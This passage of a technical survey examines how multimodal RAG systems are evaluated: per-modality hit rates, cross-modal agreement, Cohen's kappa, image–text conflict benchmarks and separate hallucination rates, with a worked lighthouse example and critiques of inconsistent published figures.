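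They do show why it helps to report both measures. Questions where the search finds nothing contribute 0 to each, so dividing the mean reciprocal rank by the hit rate gives the average reciprocal rank when the search succeeds. This is 0.93 for text and 0.85 for images. The image search in the example failed more often and also tended to rank the right image lower when it found one. LlamaIndex suggests that users could merge the scores with weights they choose, but a merged score would hide both facts.

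A later benchmark, *MKG-RAG-Bench* (2026), shows that average recall can be high despite very poor results on one type of query. Its collection is a knowledge graph, a store of facts that each link two things. With all the facts available, a caption-based search found 88.5% of the needed facts in its top 100 results for text-only queries, but only 0.3% for multimodal queries. In a test set of mostly text-only queries, the combined recall would look good even though the search found almost none of the facts needed for multimodal queries.

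Separate scores are especially informative when only one part of the system changes. *ColGraphRAG* (Kim, 2026) replaced the component that ranks images and kept the text search, table search and answering model the same, so a change in the answers can be traced to the image ranking. The old component compared single vectors, as CLIP does, while the new one compares parts of the query with parts of the image. Kim calculates Hit@1 and mean reciprocal rank on the ranked images alone. Exact answers rose from 34.2% to 42.2% on questions that need more than one kind of evidence, but only from 64.5% to 65.5% on questions that need one kind. Kim does not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

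Even separate image and text scores are fairly coarse for documents. Zhang calls for measures of whether a system found the right table or figure and whether it located evidence spread over several pages. VIS-Hit@k measures neither, because it counts a full-page screenshot as a single hit.

### The coverage results in MRAG-Suite

The second version of *MRAG-Suite*, from December 2025, reports VIS-Hit@k and TXT-MissRate for two models. The questions are either about charts or from WebQA, which covers images and text from the open web. In each case the model received the gold evidence mixed with distractors, which resemble that evidence but do not support the answer. The last column below converts the miss rate into a hit rate.

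| Questions and model | Image hit rate | Text miss rate | Text hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, Phi-4 | 81.38% | 83.00% | 17.00% |
| WebQA, Phi-4 | 14.79% | 87.00% | 13.00% |
| WebQA, Claude 3.5 | 13.00% | 83.33% | 16.67% |

On a common scale, the Phi-4 figures for images and text are 81 and 17 on charts, and 15 and 13 on WebQA. The large difference is on the chart questions and favours images, though it could come from the search, the model or the judge. Without the conversion, the text figures are 83 on charts and 87 on WebQA, which would suggest that images and text were about equal on charts and that text was far ahead on WebQA.

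Ji and Ng report answer accuracy for six models on eight sets of questions, or 48 combinations, but they give these coverage figures for only three, which is too few to support general conclusions. The two models in those three combinations date from 2024, so the figures do not describe current systems either.

It is also uncertain whether *k* is MM-RAGChecker's default of three or the experiments' maximum of five, which affects how good 14.79% is. If each question has one gold image and the distractors support nothing in the answer, the highest possible hit rate is 20% with five images and 33% with three. The 14.79% rate is not far below the first limit but less than half the second. The 81% rate on charts is far above both limits, so either most of the retrieved charts were gold, many of the distractors supported something in the answers, or the judge reported support that was not there.

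The WebQA figures have a more serious problem. Image context precision and VIS-Hit@k have the same definition, but one table gives Claude 3.5 an image context precision of 87.4% and another gives it a VIS-Hit@k of 13.00%. The tables may come from different test conditions, since distractors would be expected to lower the score. But the two figures add up to almost exactly 100, which suggests that 13.00% may be a miss rate. If so, the hit rate would be 87.0%. The same correction would turn Phi-4's 14.79% into 85.2%, close to the image context precision of the three other models on WebQA, which ranges from 87.4% to 91.4%.

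There is also evidence against this explanation. Ji and Ng report a 1.5-point difference between image and text context precision for Phi-4 on WebQA, which roughly matches 14.79 minus 13.00 but is inconsistent with an image hit rate of 85%. Readers would need the underlying labels to tell whether images and text were about equal on WebQA or images were far ahead. The chart result is more secure because Phi-4's image hit rate of 81% is near the other models' image context precision of 85–90%, and its text hit rate of 17% is within their text context precision range of 15–32%.

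### What changes coverage without changing the grounding

Even when the figures are correct, coverage depends on choices that have little to do with how well the evidence supports the answer. The simplest is *k*, the number of items retrieved. If the search for the lighthouse had returned two more irrelevant photographs and the model had written the same answer, the image hit rate would have fallen from 2/3 to 2/5, even though the support for every claim would have been the same.

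Ordinary Hit@k moves in the opposite direction, because extra results can only add chances of finding a gold item. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, the hit rate of the best page-image search rose from 53.3% for one result to 79.5% for five. Precision can still fall sharply as recall rises. When the caption search in *MKG-RAG-Bench* returned 100 results instead of 5 for text-only queries, recall rose from 47.1% to 88.5% and precision fell from 24.4% to 2.7%. For the same reason, increasing *k* to find more evidence will usually lower VIS-Hit@k, even if the answers improve.

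Three nearly identical photographs of the banded tower would each support c1 and give an image hit rate of 3/3, although the second and third add nothing. Ru and colleagues observed a small effect of this kind in text when they let neighbouring chunks overlap. Their version of context precision rose from 69.3% to 71.1% because the search returned more chunks containing the same useful information. The share of reference claims that the chunks supported hardly changed, going from 77.8% to 78.1%.

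The length of the answer also affects these rates. If the system had written only that the tower has red and white bands, I1 would be the only supporting image and the image hit rate would be 1/3. The text miss rate would stay at 2/3, because t1 supports that claim. If the system instead gave the full answer and added that fishing boats use the harbour and that a ferry runs in summer, I3 would support the first addition and t2 the second. The image hit rate would rise to 3/3 and the text miss rate would fall to 1/3, although the search results are the same and neither addition helps to describe the lighthouse.

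For a fixed set of retrieved items, adding a claim can never lower either hit rate, because the new claim may turn a miss into a hit but cannot undo the support an item gives to another claim. Coverage therefore favours systems that mention a little of everything they retrieve and penalises short answers that give exactly what the user wanted. The length of a system's answers can also differ between groups of questions. Ji and Ng found that answers averaged 45 tokens (words or parts of words) on their full set of questions and 60 on the harder ones, so comparing coverage between the two sets would partly compare answer lengths.

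Chunk size changes the text miss rate even when the text stays the same. Suppose the system had stored t1 as two chunks, one about the bands and one about the automation. Each supports one claim, so two of the four retrieved chunks are hits, and the text miss rate falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If the search still returned only three chunks and dropped the one about lenses, the rate would fall to 1/3. Splitting the chunk about ferry times instead of t1 would raise the rate to 3/4, because only one of the four chunks would be a hit. In both four-chunk versions, the model could have read the same sentences and written the same answer.

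Larger chunks do not have a consistent effect either. A longer passage is more likely to contain something that supports a claim, which raises the hit rate, but it may also contain much irrelevant text that the measure does not count. Ru and colleagues advise using fewer, larger chunks to improve context precision when the total text length is limited. In their tests, doubling the chunk size from 150 to 300 tokens raised the share of reference claims that the chunks supported from 70.3% to 77.6%. This was a real gain in evidence, because each search returned more text, but context precision alone cannot distinguish such a gain from the effect of moving the chunk boundaries.

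A scientific figure with four panels can be stored as one image or as four, and this choice changes the image hit rate in the same way that splitting t1 changes the text hit rate. A comparison between images and text therefore depends on how each is divided into items. If a system stores whole pages as images but cuts its text into short passages, each image has far more content that could support a claim than each passage does.

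Counting claims instead of items avoids the effects of chunk boundaries and extra irrelevant results. Images support three of the six claims about the lighthouse (c1, c2 and c3), and text supports two (c1 and c4). These shares stay at 3/6 and 2/6 when the system splits t1 or retrieves two more irrelevant photographs. They still depend on which claims the answer makes and how the splitter divides them, and they do not measure how much useless material the search returned. To judge both how well each kind of evidence supports the answer and how selective the search was, an evaluator needs the claim shares, the hit rates, *k*, the chunk size and the number of claims.

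## Agreement and conflict between images and text

Counting the claims that images support and the claims that text supports does not show whether they are the same claims. Ji and Ng measure the overlap with cross-modal agreement (CMA):

CMA = (claims supported by both an image and a text chunk) / (claims supported by at least one item of either kind)

In the support table, claims c1 to c4 have support, but only c1, about the red and white bands, has support from both an image (I1) and a text chunk (t1). CMA is therefore 1/4, or 25%.

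### Image share and text share

The image share is the fraction of supported claims that at least one image supports. For the lighthouse answer it is 3/4, because images support c1, c2 and c3. The text share is 2/4, because text supports c1 and c4. Both fractions leave out c5 and c6, which no image or text supports.

Adding the two shares counts c1 twice and every other supported claim once. The sum therefore exceeds 1 by exactly the overlap:

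CMA = image share + text share − 1 = 3/4 + 2/4 − 1 = 1/4

This holds for any answer with at least one supported claim, since every supported claim has support from images, text or both. The two shares determine CMA, but different pairs of shares can give the same CMA. For example, a CMA of 1/4 could also come from an image share of 1 and a text share of 1/4.

The identity also means that the shares can differ by at most 1 − CMA. They are within 10 points of each other if CMA is 90%, but if it is 10%, they may be equal or differ by as much as 90 points.

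### Two published gaps that should be equal

Ji and Ng report two gaps between images and text, one in claim recall (ΔCR) and one in claim precision (ΔCP), each calculated as the image value minus the text value. The two gaps are the same quantity if both are computed from the claim labels. Image recall is the number of claims that images support divided by the number of claims with the combined label "supported". Image precision is the same number divided by the number of claims that at least one item supports. The combining rule labels a claim "supported" exactly when at least one item supports it, so the two denominators are always equal. For the lighthouse answer, both gaps are 3/4 − 2/4, or 25 percentage points.

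The published gaps for the VLM Phi-4 on chart questions are 54.54 and 59.50 points. They could differ if one calculation pooled the claims from all answers and the other averaged the scores of individual answers. Averaging over answers in both calculations would not explain the difference, because two quantities that are equal for every answer have equal averages.

The abbreviations may also refer to other measures, since the same paper uses CR for claim recall against a reference answer and CP for context precision, the share of retrieved items that support a claim. ΔCP would then be the image hit rate minus the text hit rate. For Phi-4 on charts, this is 81.38 − 17.00, or 64.38 points, which matches neither published gap.

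With either figure for the gap between the image and text shares, images support most of the supported claims and text supports fewer than a third. The published CMA for the same questions is 13.02%, so the two shares must add up to 113.02%. A gap of 54.54 points gives an image share of 83.8% and a text share of 29.2%, while a gap of 59.50 points gives 86.3% and 26.8%.

### How much agreement chance would produce

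Some of the overlap in a CMA of 25% would occur even if image support and text support were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement between two sets of labels with the agreement expected if the sets were independent. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers mostly use it to compare annotators, and Ji and Ng report a kappa of 0.74 for the two people who identified ambiguous questions. They do not apply it to images and text, but the calculation is simple.

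| | Some text chunk supports the claim | No text chunk supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Some image supports the claim | c1 | c2, c3 |
| No image supports it | c4 | c5, c6 |

Images and text agree on three of the six claims: both support c1, and neither supports c5 or c6. The observed agreement is therefore 1/2. Images support 1/2 of all the claims and text supports 1/3. If the two were independent, both would support a claim with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and neither would with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The expected agreement is the sum of these, which is also 1/2:

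kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (1/2 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 0

The overlap is exactly what we would expect by chance, and six claims are too few to establish much more. Even the largest possible overlap, with images supporting both of the claims that text supports, would occur by chance one time in five.

The correction matters more when support is common. If images and text each supported 80% of the claims independently, both would support 64% of them, and at least one would support 96%. CMA would be 67%, far above the lighthouse figure, although kappa would again be 0.

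Kappa counts a shared lack of support as agreement, so a system could improve its kappa by inventing claims. If the lighthouse answer made six more claims that nothing supported, CMA would stay at 1/4 but kappa would rise from 0 to 0.25. Leaving out the unsupported claims does not help, because kappa can then never be above 0, and for the lighthouse answer it would be −0.5. The four counts in the table are more useful than either statistic, and readers can calculate both from them.

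### Complementary evidence and unused evidence

Ji and Ng interpret a low CMA as a sign that the model tends to commit to either images or text instead of reconciling the two. But CMA could also be low because the images and text supplied different facts, which is often the reason for retrieving both.

Suppose an answer contains only c2, about the railed gallery, and c4, about the automation in 1986. A photograph supports the first claim and a text chunk supports the second, so the answer draws on both kinds of evidence, but its CMA is 0. If another system retrieves the same items but writes only c2 and c3, leaving out everything in t1, its CMA is also 0. The shares distinguish the two answers, since they are 1/2 and 1/2 for the first and 1 and 0 for the second.

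A text share of 0, like a low text hit rate, may come from the search or the model. Here the search returned t1, so if the user asked for the automation date, the second system left out text it needed.

Questions designed to need both kinds of evidence should produce low agreement. In one type of question used by Cai and colleagues, the system has to identify something from its appearance and then find a fact about it in text. In a good answer, the photograph might support only the identification and the text only the fact, which gives a CMA of 0%. With a CMA of 100%, images alone and text alone would each support every claim in the answer, so the question would not have tested whether the system could combine them. High agreement is more useful where one source may be unreliable, for example when a model has to estimate a value from an unlabelled bar and a table gives the same number.

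### When the text is a copy of the image

An image and a text can also agree because the text was copied from the image. Several of the datasets Ji and Ng use pair an image with text that software extracted from it by optical character recognition (OCR). Their scanned pages and slides come with OCR text, and their chart questions come with the chart and its OCR text or metadata.

Suppose the lighthouse search also returned I4, a screenshot of the page from which the system extracted t1. The screenshot supports c1 and c4 because it contains the same sentences as t1. Adding it raises the image share from 3/4 to 4/4, CMA from 1/4 to 2/4, and kappa from 0 to 0.4, but provides no new evidence about the lighthouse. If the page misprinted the automation date, the screenshot and t1 would both support the wrong year. Kappa does not remove this false agreement because the labels are related, though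 only through copying.

OCR can also create false conflicts. If the software misread a clearly printed 1986 as 1936, the chunk would contradict c4, while the screenshot would support it.

If the system records where each item came from, an evaluator can avoid both problems by counting a page and its transcript as one source. In the example, c4 would no longer count as agreement, because its only image support comes from the same page as t1. The bands in c1 would still count, because I1 is a separate photograph. This method will not catch cases where one document copied its facts from another.

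The same issue affects retrieval methods that reward agreement. *BayesRAG* scores a text chunk, a cropped image and a page screenshot as a group. The score combines how strongly they support the query with a prior estimate of how likely the text and image are to be related. This is a sensible way to keep a chart with the paragraph that explains it and apart from unrelated text. But items from one page are likely to be related even if the page is wrong. The method also draws on Dempster-Shafer theory, a framework for combining uncertain evidence. The theory's standard combination rule assumes independent sources, and items from one page may not be independent.

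### CMA does not count contradictions

Suppose t1 described the tower as plain white but still gave 1986 as the year of automation. I1 would support c1 and t1 would contradict it, so CMA would fall to 0/4. It would also be 0/4 if t1 didn't mention the colour, so CMA gives a conflict and missing information the same score.

In other cases a conflict has no effect. With the original t1, if a ferry chunk described the tower as white, CMA would stay at 1/4 and the faithfulness score would not change. CMA also doesn't count agreement between an image and text that a claim is wrong. If t1 mentioned the cottage's green door, it would contradict c6, as the photograph I2 does, but CMA would leave c6 out because no item supports it.

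A separate conflict rate would cover these cases. An evaluator could take every claim with a non-neutral label on at least one image and at least one text chunk, and count how many of those claims have an image and a chunk with opposite labels. In the original table, only c1 qualifies and its labels match, so the rate is 0/1. If t1 described a white tower, the rate would be 1/1. The denominators will often be this small, so the counts need to appear with the rate.

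### How models answer when images and text disagree

A conflict rate describes the evidence but doesn't show how a model handles it. *When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) introduces the Cross-Modal Conflict Benchmark (CMC-Bench) to test this. Its 3,768 items are based on questions from ChartQA, which covers charts, and MMMU, which contains college-level questions with images. Each item has one of four types of conflict (factual, temporal, entity or granularity). In a temporal example, the image supports 2019 as the answer, but the retrieved text gives 2020.

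Each item presents the evidence in one of four conditions. The last column gives the desired response, as *CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for training and testing its own model.

| Condition | Image | Text | Desired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Supports the correct answer | Supports the correct answer | Give the answer |
| Image-correct | Supports the correct answer | Contradicts it | Give the answer |
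| Text-correct | Is wrong or swapped for another | Supports the correct answer | Give the answer |
| Both-wrong | Does not support the correct answer | Does not support the correct answer | Abstain |

Catapang tested four open vision-language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, their accuracy was between 0.17 and 0.46 lower when images and text conflicted than when they agreed. The models often favoured images or text regardless of which was right, and those that favoured text did especially badly when only the image was correct.

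The models also failed in different ways. Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of the conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B fabricated answers on 51.9%. Catapang warns against combining abstentions and fabrications into a single "hallucination" score. A user may act on an invented answer but knows to look elsewhere after receiving none.

Later results on 283 of the benchmark's questions illustrate the problem. GPT-4o abstained on 32.0% of conflicts and fabricated answers on 14.8%, a total of 46.8%. A smaller model that Jiang and colleagues had fine-tuned had almost the same total, 46.9%, but it abstained less often (28.4%) and fabricated more often (18.5%). Their final model has the highest total, 60.5%, and the lowest fabrication rate, 7.3%. That total looks too high, however, because the model's accuracy scores in the three conflict conditions allow a combined rate of at most about 50%.

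The same tests show how much harder the image-correct condition is:

| Model | Accuracy when only the image is correct | Accuracy when only the text is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before further training | 41.8% | 89.5% |
| Gemma-26B | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training on conflicts | 48.1% | 100.0% |

Training specifically on conflicts raised the image-correct score by about six points, but the score remained below half. These scores do not distinguish a preference for text from difficulty reading the images, since a model that misreads a chart may also favor a clear sentence over it.

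*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) separates the effect of format from that of content. It takes pairs of conflicting text passages, presents one as text and the other as a picture of text, and then swaps the formats. A model that follows the content should choose the same passage both times, while a model that favours text will change its choice with the format. Pictures of text are easier to control than charts or photographs, but the results may not apply to those other kinds of image.

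A preference for images or text measured on charts may not hold for other tasks either. Jiang and colleagues quote GPT-4o's scores from an earlier test, *Mixed Signals* (2025), which subtracts the percentage of answers that follow only the text from the percentage that follow only the image. GPT-4o favored the image on a task called "connectivity" (+52.3) and the text on one called "convexity" (−65.2).

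The both-wrong condition shows that image and text can agree and still be wrong. Jiang and colleagues require the two to agree in this condition, so an answer that repeats the shared error could have a CMA of 100%. The evidence alone may give the model no reason to abstain. The benchmark's official accuracy for this condition counts both abstentions and any answer that matches neither source as correct, so a score of 85% does not mean that the model abstained 85% of the time. Some of its answers may be made up, or may be correct answers it learned in training.

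### Recognising that the evidence conflicts

A model that answers correctly when an image and text conflict may not have noticed the conflict. *Clash* (2025), a benchmark for detecting contradictions between images and text, gives the example of a medical report of "no abnormalities" accompanied by an X-ray that shows a fracture. Training a model on the benchmark's examples substantially improved its ability to detect such contradictions.

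Some conflicts appear only when several details are considered together. *CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a product page with a luxury brand's logo and a suspiciously low price. In a support table, the photograph would support the claim about the brand and the text would support the claim about the price. Neither would contradict either claim, so the table would list them as complementary evidence and would not show that the product may be counterfeit.

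Their benchmark has 14,690 questions based on real material, such as shop listings, with contradictions added. Its 15 tasks are divided into three levels: perceiving details, combining them, and reasoning about conflicts. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 13 models, averaging 76.8% across the tasks. The published human average is 95.2%, but averaging the human scores across the tasks, as was done for the models, gives 91.9%, about 15 points above GPT-4.1.

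Tian and colleagues report that accuracy falls consistently from the first level to the third, citing a drop from 85.3% to 75.7% for GPT-4.1. Those figures are scores on two individual tasks. GPT-4.1's averages for the three levels are about 77%, 79% and 72%, so it performs worst on conflicts, but its accuracy does not decline steadily.

Comparing related tasks gives better evidence that combining skills is difficult. The 13 models averaged 89.6% on a task that required finding something in an image, identifying it and reading text in a marked area. Their average fell to 73.8% on a related task that added rule-based logic, and to 59.0% on one that also required comparing attributes across several frames. People's scores fell much less, from 99.5% on the first task to 88.0% on the last.

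Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *EviBench*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,182 questions about products sold in livestreams. For some questions they removed sources, and for others they edited the product text to create a conflict. Besides choosing an answer, each model had to name the state of the evidence:

- "supported": all the sources are present and they are sufficient
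- "missing": some sources are absent but the rest are sufficient
- "insufficient": the remaining sources cannot support an answer
- "conflict": a relevant contradiction remains unresolved

The model that chose the most correct answers, 86.83%, named the right state for only 38.50% of the questions. A model that always chose "missing" would score 54%, because 1,720 of the questions belong in that category. The low score does not show that the model overlooked most of the conflicts, since only 426 questions contain one. A model would also lose many points if it labelled sufficient evidence "supported" when an unneeded video was absent, even if it judged correctly whether the evidence supported an answer.

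For that reason, the separate measures in *EviBench* are more informative than the overall state score. Conflict F1 accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms. Two other measures track how often a model abstains on the 668 questions where it should and on the 2,514 where it should not. A model that refused every question would score 100% on both, so the second rate is needed to detect excessive abstention.

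Recognising a conflict does not determine which source a model follows. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, Jia, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four families of models on 1,881 pieces of knowledge with 3,997 images. The models could recognise conflicts but tended to favour what they had learned in training over the evidence supplied to them.

### Scores that grade agreement

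CMA classifies a claim as either supported by both kinds of evidence or not. Two systems from 2026 use graded scores instead, mainly to decide when to stop looking for better evidence.

*Adaptive Termination in Agentic Multimodal RAG via Cross Modal Evidence Grounding* proposes the Cross-Modal Evidence Grounding Score (CMEGS), which rates claims against text, images and structured data. Agreement among these sources is one component of the score. The score is bounded and monotonic, and it degrades gradually when one type of evidence is missing.

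CMA lacks the last two properties, if monotonicity means that additional support never lowers the score. Suppose the search also found a photograph of a sign reading "tallest lighthouse on the coast". The new image would support c5, which previously had no support, but CMA would fall from 1/4 to 1/5 because no text chunk supports c5. When a search returns only images, CMA is 0 for any answer with a supported claim, however good the images are.

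CMEGS had a correlation of 0.79 with judgements of how well answers were grounded, but that result is for the whole score and does not show how much the agreement component contributes. The system searches again until the score stops improving enough to justify another round. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, it averaged only 1.1 rounds. Because it usually stopped after the first round, the test provides little evidence of how well the stopping rule works over a longer search.

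The other system answers questions about a given image with the help of retrieved text. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, first choose passages that are relevant but do not repeat each other. After the most relevant passage, each choice is the one with the highest value of:

0.6 × relevance − 0.4 × similarity to the most similar passage already chosen

A passage with a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.12, while one with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.28, so the system ranks the second higher. This rule favours complementary evidence, at least among passages, whereas a rule based on agreement would favour repetition.

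The system then rates each passage from 1 to 5 for relevance, specificity and consistency with the image. After writing an answer, it calculates a confidence score from three parts. Coverage measures whether the passages support the main claims, consistency penalises conflicts among the passages or with the image, and specificity rewards checkable details. The system replaces its answer only if a new one scores higher.

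The consistency score, unlike CMA, distinguishes contradictions from missing information. But the confidence score is a simple average of coverage, specificity and consistency, so high scores on the first two can hide a conflict. An answer with 1.0 for coverage, 1.0 for specificity and 0.4 for consistency scores 0.8, the same as an answer with 0.8 for all three. An evaluator looking for conflicts would need to see the consistency score separately.

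CLIMB correctly answered 39.1% of the questions in InfoSeek, a set of factual questions about images, while the best earlier system in the comparison answered 33.7%. This is evidence that the method improves answers, but it does not test whether the consistency score detects conflicts correctly. The model that writes the answers also does the scoring, and Gao and colleagues caution that the score is neither an independent check nor a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. If the model misreads the image when writing the answer, it may misread it the same way when checking for a conflict.

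## Hallucination rates for images and for text

In the lighthouse table, claim c5 says that the lighthouse is the tallest on the coast. All six of its labels are neutral, so nothing supports the claim, and the labels give no reason to count it against either the images or the text. Coverage and agreement don't have this problem because they count supported claims, and every supporting item is either an image or a text chunk. Separate hallucination rates for images and text require some further fact about each unsupported claim, and the choice of that fact can determine which rate is higher.

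### Why V-HR and D-HR are always zero

Ji and Ng define one hallucination rate for images, V-HR, and one for text, D-HR (the letters presumably stand for "visual" and "document"):

V-HR = (neutral claims that at least one image supports) / (neutral claims)

D-HR = (neutral claims that at least one text chunk supports) / (neutral claims)

"Neutral" here is the combined label. A claim gets this label only when every retrieved item is neutral towards it, so no claim can appear in either numerator. Both rates are therefore 0 for an answer with at least one neutral claim, and undefined (0/0) for an answer with none.

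In the lighthouse answer, c5 is the only neutral claim and no item supports it, so both rates are 0/1. If the formulas included contradicted claims, they would also count c6, about the blue door, and both rates would be 0/2, because the rule also uses the "contradicted" label only for claims that no item supports. A more accurate judge would not change the zeros, since they follow from the definitions.

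Ji and Ng nevertheless report a V-HR of 66.87% for Phi-4 on chart questions. On WebQA, they report 12.41% for Phi-4 and 32.44% for Claude 3.5. These values must come from a different calculation. Ji and Ng say the two rates cover hallucinations mistakenly labelled as entailed, which suggests that they used one set of labels to identify hallucinations and another to identify supported claims.

The hallucination labels might have been based on the gold evidence alone. All three results come from tests that mixed gold evidence with distractors, so a distractor could support a claim that the gold items did not. For example, if I1 and t1 are the gold items for the lighthouse question, claims c3, c5 and c6 have no gold support. The photograph I2 supports c3, so V-HR is 1/3 and D-HR is 0/3.

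They might also have come from a reference answer. The reference list used earlier for InfoR omits c2, c5 and c6. I1 supports c2, so V-HR is again 1/3, but it now counts the gallery instead of the cottage. Photographs show both, and people would not normally call either a hallucination.

Another of Ji and Ng's results fits the gold-evidence explanation slightly better. The share of supported claims rose to about 90% when the model received only gold evidence, and they conclude that distractors harm grounding. Under their combining rule, a claim copied from a distractor is supported because the distractor is a retrieved item, so copying would lower the share only if support from distractors did not count. This evidence is weak, since distractors might also lead a model to write claims that match nothing it received.

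Inconsistent judging is a less likely explanation. If the judge had labelled every claim twice, it would have had to label two-thirds of the claims it called neutral in one pass as supported by an image in the other, and judging that inconsistent would make all the scores useless.

With either alternative set of labels, a high V-HR means that images support many of the claims that failed a different test. It does not mean that Phi-4 made up two-thirds of what it wrote about the charts, although the name suggests this.

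### Totals above 100%

Ji and Ng also report hallucination and faithfulness scores separately for images and text on two sets of questions. These pairs appear to come from checking every claim against the images alone and then against the text alone. The two shares should never exceed 100% together, but they do in five of these twelve cases, as they did for Qwen on the MRAG-Bench questions:

| Questions and model | Images: hallucination + faithfulness | Text: hallucination + faithfulness |
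|---|---|---|
| Charts, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.3 + 54.9 = 112.2% | 58.9 + 7.8 = 66.7% |
| Charts, LLaVa-v1.6-34B | 57.4 + 50.5 = 107.9% | 66.8 + 8.8 = 75.6% |
| Charts, Claude 3.5 | 24.9 + 65.1 = 90.0% | 87.3 + 10.6 = 97.9% |
| WebQA, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.8 + 52.5 = 115.3% | 70.4 + 7.9 = 78.3% |
| WebQA, LLaVa-v1.6-34B | 64.5 + 50.2 = 114.7% | 70.8 + 6.2 = 77.0% |
| WebQA, Claude 3.5 | 26.6 + 62.7 = 89.3% | 98.8 + 10.7 = 109.5% |

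The problem also appears beyond these two sets. The full results cover three models on eight sets of questions, most with a single pair of scores instead of separate pairs for images and text. The two scores add up to more than 100% in 21 of the 24 combinations, using the image pair where there are separate pairs. The highest total is 124.6%, for Claude 3.5 on Visual-RAG, whose questions require a search for photographs.

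If the two shares add up to at most 100% for every answer, their averages over the same answers also add up to at most 100%. The averages could add up to more than 100% only if they covered different answers, for example because the program dropped some answers from one calculation but not the other.

RAGChecker's definitions do not resolve the problem either. Under them, the shares of supported claims, self-knowledge and hallucinations must add up to 100%, but including Qwen's self-knowledge score of 8.3% for images on charts would bring its total to 120.5%.

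Ji and Ng report that overall, 68% of the claims made by their main baseline model, LLaVa, were supported and 32% were hallucinated. These figures add up to 100% but do not fit the detailed results. LLaVa's faithfulness is at most 65.5% on any of the eight sets, and its hallucination rate is at least 37.0%, so no average of the detailed scores could give the overall ones.

Even with correct arithmetic, checking claims against one kind of evidence at a time would not measure hallucination. For the lighthouse answer, the images are neutral towards c4 and c5, giving an image rate of 2/6, and the text is neutral towards c2, c3, c5 and c6, giving a text rate of 4/6. But the photographs support c2 and c3, and t1 supports c4. The method penalises an answer for combining facts from different sources, which is the purpose of multimodal retrieval.

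This probably accounts for the most alarming number in the table, the 98.8% text hallucination rate for Claude 3.5 on WebQA. Images supported 62.7% of the claims in the same answers, so the model cannot have made up nearly everything. The text chunks had little to do with what it wrote. In all six rows, the hallucination rate is higher for text and the faithfulness score is higher for images. These results seem to show that images supported more of the claims than text did, but not that the models invented more facts of the kind found in text.

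### Assigning an error to images or text

A usable definition must specify which claims count as failures and what links a failure to images or text. The calculations below count both c5 and c6 as failures, whereas Ji and Ng's hallucination rate leaves out the contradicted claim, c6.

The most natural way to assign a claim to a rate is by its subject. Claims about appearance count towards the image rate, and claims about recorded facts count towards the text rate. In the lighthouse answer, c1, c2, c3 and c6 are about appearance and one of them fails, so the image rate is 1/4. The other two claims are the automation date and the comparison with other lighthouses, and one of them fails, so the text rate is 1/2.

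These rates divide by all the claims about each subject. V-HR and D-HR instead divide by the total number of failed claims, so both would be 1/2 here, and they would show only how the failures are split between the two kinds. A system that made one error in a hundred claims about appearance, and no other errors, would then have an image rate of 100%.

*ZINA* (2026), a system that finds and corrects errors in VLM-written text, divides them more finely, into six types: object, relation, attribute, text, number and fact. A judge could check for most of these using the image alone, but would usually need an outside record to check for factual errors. *ZINA* does not involve retrieval, but a judge could apply its categories to claims in answers based on retrieved sources.

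Some claims are hard to place in such a scheme. Ji and Ng describe an answer that correctly says a dog is catching a frisbee but invents the dog's colour and breed. The colour is a matter of appearance, but the breed is only partly visible, and naming it takes knowledge that the photograph does not contain. Chart questions are even harder to classify because the height of a bar is both a visual feature and a recorded fact.

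A false claim about a recorded fact can also come from misreading an image. Chen, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG*, discuss people who wear smart glasses and ask questions such as "does this contain sodium?" To answer, the system has to recognise the product and then look up its contents. If it mistakes one soup for another and accurately reports the second soup's sodium content, the false claim comes from the recognition step.

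Another definition assigns a claim to whichever kind of evidence contradicts it. Four claims (c1, c2, c3 and c6) have a non-neutral label from at least one image, and the images contradict only c6, so the image rate is 1/4. Text has a non-neutral label only for c1 and c4 and contradicts neither, so the text rate is 0/2. This definition has a firmer basis than the last one because a particular item shows that the claim is wrong. But it ignores c5, and a system could improve its score by replacing claims that the evidence might refute with claims that no retrieved item could confirm or refute. The rates also rise with the number of items, since each extra photograph could contradict a claim.

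An evaluator using this definition has to decide what to do when sources disagree. If a ferry chunk dated the automation to 1991, the text would both support and contradict c4. Counting only claims with the combined label "contradicted" would keep c4 out of the text rate but would hide the conflict.

Citations, if the answer has them, are another way to link claims to images or text. Suppose the model had cited I1 for c1, c2 and c5, I2 for c3 and c6, and t1 for c4. Two of the five claims that cite an image fail, and the only claim that cites text is supported. The failure of c5 now counts against images because the model cited a photograph for a claim about the height of other lighthouses. A citation shows which evidence the model offered for a claim, but the claim may have come from somewhere else, and claims without citations remain unassigned.

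| Basis for assigning the claim | Image rate | Text rate | What happens to c5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the claim | 1/4 | 1/2 | Counts against text |
| Evidence that contradicts it | 1/4 | 0/2 | Does not count |
| Evidence that the answer cites | 2/5 | 0/1 | Counts against images |

For the same answer, one definition gives a higher hallucination rate for text and the other two give a higher rate for images. Grouping claims by subject seems best for most purposes, because it covers every failure and works for answers without citations. An evaluator can then report contradicted and neutral claims separately within each group, which separates misread photographs from claims that the search failed to cover.

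None of these definitions identifies what caused an error. Ji and Ng looked for the causes by reading 50 incorrect answers. In 40% of them, the system had retrieved the right image or chart but the model misread or ignored it, and in 30%, the model had part of the evidence but failed to combine it. Misreading an image and ignoring it are different faults, but reading the answer is often not enough to tell which occurred.

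### Sorting questions by where the answer lies

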